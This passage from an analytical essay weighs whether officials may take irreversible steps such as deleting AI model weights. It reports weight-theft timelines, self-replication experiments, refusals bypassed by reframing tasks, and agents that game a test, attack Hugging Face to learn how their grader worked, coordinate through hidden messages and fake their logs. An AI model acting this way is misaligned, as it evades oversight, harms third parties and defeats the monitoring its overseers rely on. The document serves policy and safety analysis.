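Defenders of precaution can reply that officials who say both of their choices are permanent may have overlooked another one. Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* accepts that someone choosing between offshore oil and nuclear power has to weigh risks on both sides, but it objects to treating every choice as if the risks were equal. Energy conservation could replace many offshore wells, and it carries no appreciable risk of its own. Similarly, a second key in an offline safe would spare the duty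 officer the dilemma. This reply is strongest before an emergency, when there is still time to prepare such an alternative.

The other reply draws on *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), which notes that people can treat precaution as a procedural requirement. Such a requirement places general conditions on how someone chooses a policy but does not pick the policy. On that reading, the reversibility limit only bars an official from destroying something unique before anyone else has looked at the case. That answers the charge of incoherence, but it does not help much if the procedure takes a week and the theft takes an hour, since the procedure then settles the outcome as surely as a rule would.

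### Omission bias

One possible explanation for a rule that applies close scrutiny to acts but none to failures to act is *omission bias*, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm from doing something.

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 20 people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu completely, but its side effects might also kill some children. Participants marked the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child, and then the highest at which they would support a law requiring vaccination. Anyone who cared only about the number of deaths would accept any rate below 10. The average answer was about 5.5 for their own child and 5.75 for the law, so the average participant would have refused a vaccine that killed 6 children in 10,000 to prevent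 a flu that killed 10.

In another version, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so any children who died would die of flu. People then accepted about 7 deaths in 10,000. A given death rate would mean the same number of dead children in both versions, but people tolerated a higher rate when the vaccine was not the cause.

Missing information made people even more reluctant. Ritov and Baron told them that only 100 children in 10,000 were vulnerable to the side effects, that nobody could test for this, and that the overall risk was unchanged. The average for their own child fell to 4.35. When the researchers added that the vulnerability came from a chemical in the body, which nobody could test for either, the average fell to 3.2. Ritov and Baron think that people want to find out more before acting, even when that is impossible. The duty officer will also want to find out more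 first, and would want to just as strongly if the answer were certain to come too late.

Their paper also mentions a dispute about seeding clouds to weaken hurricanes. Some people argued that officials could rightly refuse, even if seeding would reduce the total damage, because the damage would fall on different people and the officials would be responsible for it. That is close to the choice between a company that loses its model and strangers who might suffer from a theft.

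Omission bias could explain why the reversibility limit appeals to people, but the experiments don't show that the limit is wrong. Ritov and Baron think that people usually have good reasons to judge acts more harshly than omissions. Someone who fails to act often doesn't know what will happen, while someone who acts more often means to cause the result. Preferring omissions becomes a mistake when the person choosing knows the consequences of both options. The subjects in the experiments knew the exact death rates, but a duty officer has only a guess at *p* and an even rougher one at *L*.

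Ritov and Baron themselves report that most people in their studies did not show the bias, though a substantial minority did. They also cite earlier work in which people in positions of responsibility leaned towards acting. Scientific American describes a later online study that asked 2,400 people to choose between a flu with a 10 per cent chance of death and a vaccine with a 5 per cent chance. Those who played a parent, a doctor or a medical director setting guidelines for many patients were all more likely to choose the vaccine than those who chose only for themselves.

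If officials behave like the medical directors, they may need less encouragement to act than critics of the limit suppose. But the directors are imaginary, and real officials also think about lawsuits and their careers.

### Trusting officials to weigh the risks

An official can apply the formula only if free to act on a rough judgement. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend that kind of freedom in *Terror in the Balance*, a book about security and liberty after September 2001. Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) reproduces the core of their argument.

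Posner and Vermeule imagine a frontier along which a government can increase security only by giving up some liberty. A rational, well-functioning government is already on this frontier when an emergency strikes, and moves along it as the danger grows or fades. Judges have less information and less security expertise than the government, so they have no reason to expect to choose better. Posner and Vermeule conclude that judges should uphold any emergency measure with a rational basis, which in practice means almost all of them.

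Posner and Vermeule also answer three common objections. Some critics say that frightened officials overestimate the benefits of security. Posner and Vermeule reply that fear can improve decisions by overcoming inertia, and that judges panic too. Others worry that a majority will put the burden of its safety on a minority, but Posner and Vermeule answer that majorities could just as easily demand too much liberty. Still others expect emergency powers to stay in place after the emergency ends. Posner and Vermeule find no evidence of this in the history of American security policy, which contradicts Gross, who expected emergency measures to carry over into ordinary law.

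In *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11*, Posner states a broader version of the view, that legislatures as well as courts should defer to the executive's decisions in a national security emergency. A legislature that wrote the reversibility limit into a statute would be refusing to defer.

Posner and Vermeule's argument fits reversible measures much better than irreversible ones. For them, a well-functioning government must be as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to restrict it at the start. But even if they are right that there is no ratchet, a government can't restore a model after deleting the last copy, so a court that defers on the first night gives up its only chance to save the model.

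Posner attributes another reply to Stephen Holmes, who argues that an executive bound by rules will make better choices in a crisis than one without them. But this argument supports having rules in general, so it gives no reason to prefer a ban on deleting the last copy over other rules. Lawmakers could instead tell officials to destroy a key whenever intruders have taken the encrypted files and got into the server that stores the key. That rule would be just as firm, and it would require the step that the limit forbids.

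Other readers doubted that Posner and Vermeule were as neutral as they said. The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference* calls their answers to the three fears cogent, but suggests there is a sleight of hand in their claim to have "no brief to defend the Bush administration's choices".

Vermeule's own work comes closer to the objection to the limit. *Precautionary Principles in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule 2012) examines constitutional rules that people defend as precautions against dictatorship, biased judges or officials who abuse their power. The reversibility limit is a precaution of the same type. Critics of such rules go back to Alexander Hamilton and include Justice Robert Jackson, whose *Korematsu* dissent warned of the loaded weapon. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule puts the formula into words when he recommends weighing all the relevant risks of both action and inaction,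 which he takes to be the lesson of modern risk regulation.

In *Constitutional Rulemaking Without a Style*, Vermeule (2014) also presents the strongest version of the precautionary view, which is that once officials have abused their power, it may be too late to do anything about it, and the worst abuses prevent their own correction, so abuse can be as permanent as theft. *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of Vermeule's book, praises his nuance but finds no reason to give up firm precautionary rules.

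If everyone agrees that both kinds of permanent loss matter, they can still disagree about which is more likely. Vermeule would have officials or constitution-makers estimate the likelihood of each. His critics expect those estimates to be biased toward giving officials more power, because the officials who make them want that power.

### How often nobody stops a harmful system

Evidence from real incidents suggests that under-reaction is common. Perez studied harms and near-harms in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez settled their disagreements using rules fixed in advance and personal review. Perez then excluded cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

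In 972 of the incidents, or about 80 per cent, nobody and nothing stopped the system. In 340 of those, someone had a way to stop it and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but nobody had provided for one. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked the legal authority or an institution to order a stop, and that 126 lacked the technology. A stop was possible, at least in principle, in every incident.

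Courts' use of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is a typical case of missing authority. Researchers and litigants documented its errors and racial bias for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it. By contrast, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, nobody had built a system that could recognise the danger in time.

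Even when a system was stopped, the stop was rarely automatic. Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies withdrawing their own products, 58 were orders from government agencies or the executive, and only 32 were built-in technical cut-offs.

These figures need some caution because the database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. Perez also did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already done. The two models agreed about whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent of incidents. When no other rule settled whether a stop was unused or missing, Perez classed it as unused, so the figure of 340 may be too high. The figure for missing authority depends heavily on the choice to count deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal problem.

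Perez also describes people ignoring emergency stop buttons right beside them. Early one morning in February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked emergency button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind passengers about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

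Training and clear rules do not always solve the problem. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and try again if the approach is unstable, for example because the plane is coming in too fast. They do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report cited by Perez. The industry has responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

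All this is evidence that people under-react, but it does not show that the reversibility limit is the cause. The limit would have allowed the stops that people failed to use, since staff can restart an escalator and a pilot who goes around can land a few minutes later. Most of the stops that Perez looked for in the AI incidents, such as withdrawing a product or suspending a permit, are also reversible, and in most of the 632 cases without a stop, nobody had the authority to order any. The natural remedy for those cases is to give someone the power to suspend a harmful system and make sure they use it, and permission to delete models would add little to that.

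The pattern is different for agents, which in Perez's data include self-driving vehicles and robots. Of the agents that could have had a stop but didn't, 30 lacked the technical means and only 5 lacked the authority. New legal powers alone would have done little in most of those cases, because nobody could have carried out an order to stop. But the numbers are small, and 23 of the 30 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots. Only six involved software agents, the kind most likely to copy themselves or resist a shutdown. Resistance appeared in just two of the 1,213 incidents. In one, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it.

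In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should build the means to stop dangerous AI development before they need them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as the likely result of the present course. They call the technology, law and institutions needed for this an "Off Switch", and they list what a suitable emergency response plan would look like among the questions researchers still have to answer.

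This kind of preparation would change the numbers in the formula. If engineers build reversible stops that work on agents, *r* rises towards *s* and very little is lost by keeping the limit.

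## When theft, publication or spread can no longer be undone

The case for an exception assumes that some harms become permanent before any court can review them. Whether they do, and how much warning an official gets, depends on whether thieves copy the model, its developer publishes it, or it copies itself.

### How long a theft takes

A theft becomes permanent when a complete, readable copy of the weights reaches a machine that the owner can't control. The thieves can then copy it as often as they like. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) points out that stolen weights cannot be "unreleased". A government would have few options and might have to negotiate with everyone who held a copy. The paper concludes that most preparation for a theft should go into preventing it.

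The time available to stop a theft depends mainly on how fast the thief can copy the files out. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second and just over nine days at 10 megabits per second.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
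| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months |

A developer can therefore gain more time to stop a theft by capping outgoing traffic. Text takes up very little space, so a company whose model mostly writes text can set a low cap without its customers noticing. This gets harder as models produce more audio and video, because the cap has to leave room for them and thieves can hide stolen data among them.

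Part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so stopping a theft still helps until nearly all the data has left. If copying takes nine days, staff who notice on the seventh can still stop it by disconnecting the server, which is reversible. At 1 gigabit per second, they have a little over two hours to notice the traffic, find someone with authority and agree on what to do.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, by which time a thief copying a model's weights at 10 megabits per second would have finished. AI developers presumably watch their weights more closely than ordinary companies watch their networks, but the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) does not rely on detection. It calls for a hardware cap on transfer speed, set low enough for the model's size that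 thieves could not copy the weights in any useful time, even if nobody noticed them.

Thieves can also shorten the time available to stop them by compressing the weights before copying them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that this could cut the copying time from months to days. A cap on network traffic also can't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

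Encryption gives the defenders more time, as in the duty officer's case. If the thieves there had copied decrypted weights, there would be no key to destroy. Deleting the company's own copy would then help only if it happened before the copying finished, because after that it would leave only the thieves with the model.

### How well developers protect their weights

RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of model weights on a five-level security scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an assessment from mid-2026, puts the frontier developers at roughly level three, which can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level four can probably stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, and level five might stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

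*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's risk assessment, explains that Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic believes that no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default and that fewer accounts have standing access to systems containing weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the company enforces its traffic limits in the network, while level four requires enforcement in hardware. An intruder who took over the network equipment might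 be able to lift the limits. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* also argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that supply its computing power.

The recent breaches show attackers getting close to valuable models, but none is a known theft of a frontier model's weights:

- In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology.
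- In April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a software flaw to get into several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected users. They could use the models but did not reach the weights.
- In October 2026 criminals twice broke into Fireworks, a company that provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they took billing records, datasets and other AI-related data.

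In the April case, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had already had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. If they had been copying a terabyte of weights at 10 megabits per second, they would have finished days before anyone responded.

The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the owner might never notice because it would still have its copy. According to the same blog post, Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as companies close off the easier ways to get at a model's abilities.

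One of those easier ways is *distillation*, which means training a new model on another model's answers, without taking its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports an American government warning that six China-based AI firms had used it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the new model measurably better at high-risk tasks. No single answer is decisive, so there is no last moment to stop the attack, and suspending the accounts helps at any stage. Deleting the original model would not recover the answers already collected.

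### What publication makes permanent

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. That July, Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor.

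The LLaMA leak is practically irreversible because the files are still in circulation. It did little harm compared with the disasters people feared, because the model was not very capable, and few people would want to steal it now.

Developers now publish far more capable models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, and that researchers believe this is closing its gap with the United States. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5 to invited users, but the blogger who summarised its risk report thinks GLM 5.3, which has no such restriction, is equally capable.

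A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It can remove the files from its own page, but not from their computers. The model runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't suspend users' accounts or update their copies. Websites can block files that exactly match the original, but compressing or retraining the model produces files that don't match. Retraining can also remove the model's safeguards. And since the copies are in many countries, no single court can order everyone to delete them.

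After a dangerous model is published, governments can still make it harder to find, prosecute people who misuse it and protect possible targets. Wasil and colleagues imagine users who bypass a published model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. By then a government would have to look for the weapon and the people making it, because deleting the developer's copy of the model would not stop them.

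Publishing a model's weights becomes irreversible at upload, or very soon afterwards, when the first stranger finishes a download. The developer chooses when to upload and usually knows the date weeks in advance, so an official who worries about the model can order a delay, which is fully reversible. Companies sometimes delay releases on their own. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if the company's progress by January is unsatisfactory. A company can still withdraw a model after release if customers reach it only through the company's servers, but not if it has published the weights.

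So publication is a good reason for a power to delay, but it does very little to justify a power to destroy. The hard cases are accidental uploads and foreign developers who ignore an order to delay. For an accidental upload, taking the file down within minutes may be enough, and the website's download records could show whether anyone had already copied it.

### Can models copy themselves?

To copy itself, a model has to get out of the machine it runs on, find another machine powerful enough to run it, break in or rent space there, copy its weights over and start them. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tested such skills one at a time, in 20 groups of tasks that also covered obtaining other resources and keeping the copy running. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

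RepliBench did not test whether a model could carry out the whole copying process from start to finish. Other researchers had shown this, with a 70 per cent success rate for one open-weight model, but they had given the model access to the second machine. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research instead put an AI agent on one machine and told it to break into another, which ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, steal a password, transfer a model's weights and the software that runs them, and start the copy. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy answered requests.

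| Model controlling the agent | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
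| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead. Their results measure how well they can break in and set up a model, which is most of what self-copying requires. The second column matters because, although models often refused the task, Air and colleagues found that describing it as a hacking competition or a safety test could get around the refusals.

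The researchers also tested whether the copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, and the copies went on to Finland and India, using a different security flaw each time. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. In many trials of the later steps with the larger Qwen model, the second step succeeded 9 per cent of the time and the third 6 per cent.

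These conditions were much easier than those on the real internet. Each target had one simple flaw, no defences such as a firewall or intrusion detection, and a password stored where real web applications rarely keep one. The agent knew the target's name in advance. Each target also had the expensive graphics processors needed to run a large model, which most servers lack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines with weak security would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

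But newer models are better hackers. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged it a meaningful leap in offensive cyber capability. Today's strongest models would therefore probably succeed more often on the same targets than the table shows, though nobody can convert the table's figures into a success rate for well-defended targets.

A model that can copy itself will not necessarily try. Up to the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though success rates on its tests had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years. Models do make attempts when researchers give them a reason. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when given control of a computer cluster under operational pressure. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer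 test of this kind, in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service that an agent has to maintain, giving the agent a practical reason to start more copies.

Models have also attacked real computers without permission. In July 2026 the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten runs, models acted against real targets, as they had in the Hugging Face break-in. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 or another model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for it. A self-copying system would need similar skills, but after breaking into a computer it would still have to install a working copy there.

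A person could also deliberately launch a self-copying model, even if the model would never copy itself unprompted.

### Doubling

Suppose ten copies of a model are running on hacked servers and their number doubles every six hours. After *t* hours there are 10 × 2^(*t*/6) copies. After two days, or eight doublings, there are 2,560.

Whether the number of copies could double in six hours depends on how often attempts succeed. Air and colleagues put the time for each replication at 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, one copy can make 6 to 12 attempts in six hours. At a 19 per cent success rate, it would produce about one to two new copies on average, so the number would at least double. At the 6 per cent rate from the third step, it would produce fewer than one, and growth would be slower. Both figures assume that there is always another vulnerable machine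 to attack. If only 500 suitable machines existed, growth at the assumed rate would stop before the end of the second day.

Suppose a response team has a 99 per cent chance of finding and disabling each copy, and must get all of them to end the outbreak. If these chances are independent, the chance of getting every copy is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of copies.

| Hours since there were ten copies | Copies | Chance of removing every copy |
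|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 6 | 20 | 82% |
| 12 | 40 | 67% |
| 18 | 80 | 45% |
| 24 | 160 | 20% |
| 30 | 320 | 4% |
| 48 | 2,560 | practically zero |

The team's chances keep falling, but success never suddenly becomes impossible. Even if an attempt fails, removing 99 per cent of the copies gains about 40 hours before the number recovers, and the team can use that time to fix the flaw the copies are exploiting. The independence assumption is also crude. One action may stop every copy if they all depend on the same security flaw or cloud company, but if some copies have changed how they hide, the team may miss that whole group.

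Early detection therefore helps more than a dramatic response later. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The paper also found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response to such an incident. One reason may be that the numbers in the table change smoothly, so any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

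### How permanent is "irreversible"?

So far, "irreversible" has meant that nobody can get every copy back, regardless of how much harm the remaining copies can do. A stored copy is harmless until someone runs it, and running a large model takes computing power.

Smaller models need surprisingly little computing power. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the hardware for Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, so running a thousand copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. A thief who paid for that would leave billing records, and the most capable models need far more hardware. Criminals can avoid the bills by using other people's machines. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed AI models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The need for computing power limits how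 many copies can run at once, but it probably can't stop a determined group from running one.

Police can seize machines, and cloud companies can disconnect them. This works best against busy copies, because their power use and network traffic make them easier to find. It works badly against copies kept offline or in countries that refuse to cooperate.

A copied model also loses its advantage as better models are released. In the Palisade experiment, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. By May 2026 anyone could download Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded in 33 per cent. Someone who stole Opus 4 on the day of its release would have had, at least on this task, less than a year's lead over people who waited for a free model. If open-weight models keep catching up, a thief mostly gains time, so the official's estimate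 of the loss should count only the harm the thief could do during that lead, plus any harm that a free model would never have made possible.

Old computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, also suggest that permanent spread need not be a catastrophe. Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onwards. It was never completely removed, and hundreds of thousands of computers still had it years later. Cleaning it up cost a lot of money, but for most of that time it was a nuisance that security companies tracked.

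WannaCry, a less comforting example, locked the files on more than 200,000 computers within days in May 2017 and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. A security researcher stopped most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. Most of the damage came from those first hours, and the infections that lingered for years did much less harm. An AI system might be harder to get rid of than either worm, because it could look for new flaws after defenders had fixed the old ones.

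The argument that stolen copies matter less as they go out of date fails for harms that need only one use. If someone uses a stolen model to design a pathogen and releases it, it makes no difference that the model is out of date a year later. The same is true of an attack that destroys equipment in a power grid. Wasil and colleagues describe a foreign state that uses a stolen model to build more powerful ones, in which case even a short lead could grow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, and an official would need to make a similar distinction. Officials urgently need to know what irreparable harm a stolen model's new owners could do in the next few months. For most models the answer is still "not very much", but for the strongest it is less clear, and officials may have to decide before anyone has finished testing them.

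### When an official can see the deadline

An official is most likely to know how much time is left when a theft is still in progress. If 600 gigabytes have yet to leave and the traffic is running at 100 megabits per second, the thieves will finish in about 13 hours. That estimate could be wrong, since the thieves may speed up or may have compressed the files, but it gives the official a deadline. If an encrypted copy has already left, the deadline depends on how close the intruders are to getting the key, which is much harder to estimate. If staff don't discover the theft until a month later, it is too late to stop it.

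Publication has the clearest deadline of the three, and an irreversible step is least useful there. This is because a delay works before the upload, and once other people have the files, destroying anything the official controls would not help.

Autonomous spread has no comparable deadline after the first copy escapes. Acting at noon is better than acting at midnight, but an official could not truthfully tell a court that either was the last chance. A law that allowed irreversible steps only at the last possible moment would therefore be almost impossible to apply to a spreading system. Officials could claim at almost any time that the moment had come, and their critics could always reply that waiting a few more hours would have made little difference.

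## Whether reversible steps can work in time

Officials need to know how long they have and how much a reversible step will achieve in that time (*r* in the formula). For a running AI agent, *r* depends mainly on where someone tries to halt it and how soon anyone notices a problem.

### Six places to halt an agent

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to buy stock. The agent's program runs on a rented server and sends the model a description of the situation. The model replies with an instruction, such as "order 400 units", and the program carries it out through a supplier's website and the wholesaler's bank. If the agent starts spending wildly, someone could halt it at any of the six places Perez identifies.

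| Place | What a halt achieves | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider stops answering this agent, so it gets no new instructions | Orders already in the queue; the program, which may switch to another company's model |
| Tools and services | The agent can no longer pay, send messages or log in | The agent's reasoning, and any login that nobody has cancelled |
| The program's server | Nothing passes between the model and the tools | Copies of the program and scheduled tasks on other servers |
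| The model's servers | Those machines produce no output for any customer | The same model in other data centres |
| The chips | The hardware refuses to compute, whatever software is in charge | Chips without this feature, and the ordinary processors that run the program |
| The power supply | Every machine in the building stops once the backup power is gone | Everything in other buildings |

The halts lower in the table are harder for an agent to get around, but they also stop more systems that were working properly. Cancelling logins is often the best place to start, because an agent that can't log in anywhere can do little damage even if it keeps reasoning. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that does this. An operator can halt one request, one agent or a company's whole account, and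 the product blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs.

An operator can block only the credentials it knows about, and an agent may find others. An order may also have to reach several firms at once. Under H.R. 9917, the order would go to the company offering the model, which may have no control over the agent's program or tools.

### Cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper published in October, concluded that American officials could not count on halting an AI system by cutting its electricity. If the government decided tomorrow that a system had escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut its power fast enough.

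The paper treats a power cut as the last of six responses, after monitoring, voluntary disconnection, a shutdown by the developer, a shutdown by the data centre's operator and a forced disconnection from the network. In its example, the earlier responses fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments that it calls consulting fees. It creates new logins for itself, so nobody has a full list of the logins to cancel. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't shut it down because it controls neither the adapted model nor the hardware.

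Officials would first have to find the right building. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the agent could be at any one of many small, inconspicuous sites. If officials found the site and persuaded the utility to disconnect it, the data centre would switch to backup power, and its generators could run for as long as someone brought fuel. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running.

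Someone inside the building could switch off both supplies, so the operator matters more than the electricity company. If the operator refuses, the most realistic route is a court order, which takes time. The law on forcing network companies to cut off a site is unsuitable or untested, and one missed connection would leave the agent online.

Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might brush aside the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. They worry more about moderately dangerous systems, where officials would hesitate. They also warn that a capable system might sabotage the earlier responses by deceiving the people who could order a shutdown or taking over the computers that would carry it out. And if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't work.

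Limiting officials to reversible steps causes none of these obstacles, since they can restore power after cutting it. Permission to destroy the servers wouldn't help them find the building.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence of how reversible steps work against real agents comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As OpenAI explained in its technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access, but all of them could fetch software from a shared store called Artifactory.

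Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in the shared store and left messages there as folder names.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to rely on other AI agents to read most of the records.

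Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They kept going because they thought a grader would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answers the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have just handed in the answers.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
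|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to agents probing its research network; the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After the agents' traffic crashes the shared store, OpenAI takes it offline, cancels their credentials and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through another flaw in the store |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset |
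| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI starts stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in |
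| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last running version of the model family mainly responsible |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion from its own side, without needing to know which model was attacking or who was running it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intruders, and its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were using a hacked customer's sandbox there as a base.

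It also helped that nobody had wiped that base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying it recovered some of the agents' logs from the base while stopping the intrusion. Investigators used those logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

The source of the attack wasn't traced until a week after Hugging Face had ended it, even though the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, while investigating a different alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response.

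### Were reversible steps enough?

Reversible steps ended the attack, but late. The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers within 13 hours of running their first command on one of its machines. By the time Hugging Face locked them out, they had downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. A similar two-day attack on a hospital or a power company could have done permanent harm.

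Hugging Face was also lucky. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The researchers suspect that an outside process killed these agents, but they don't know what it was. The remaining agents weren't trying very hard to stay. When their access stopped working, one concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. An agent trying to survive might have prepared other ways back in.

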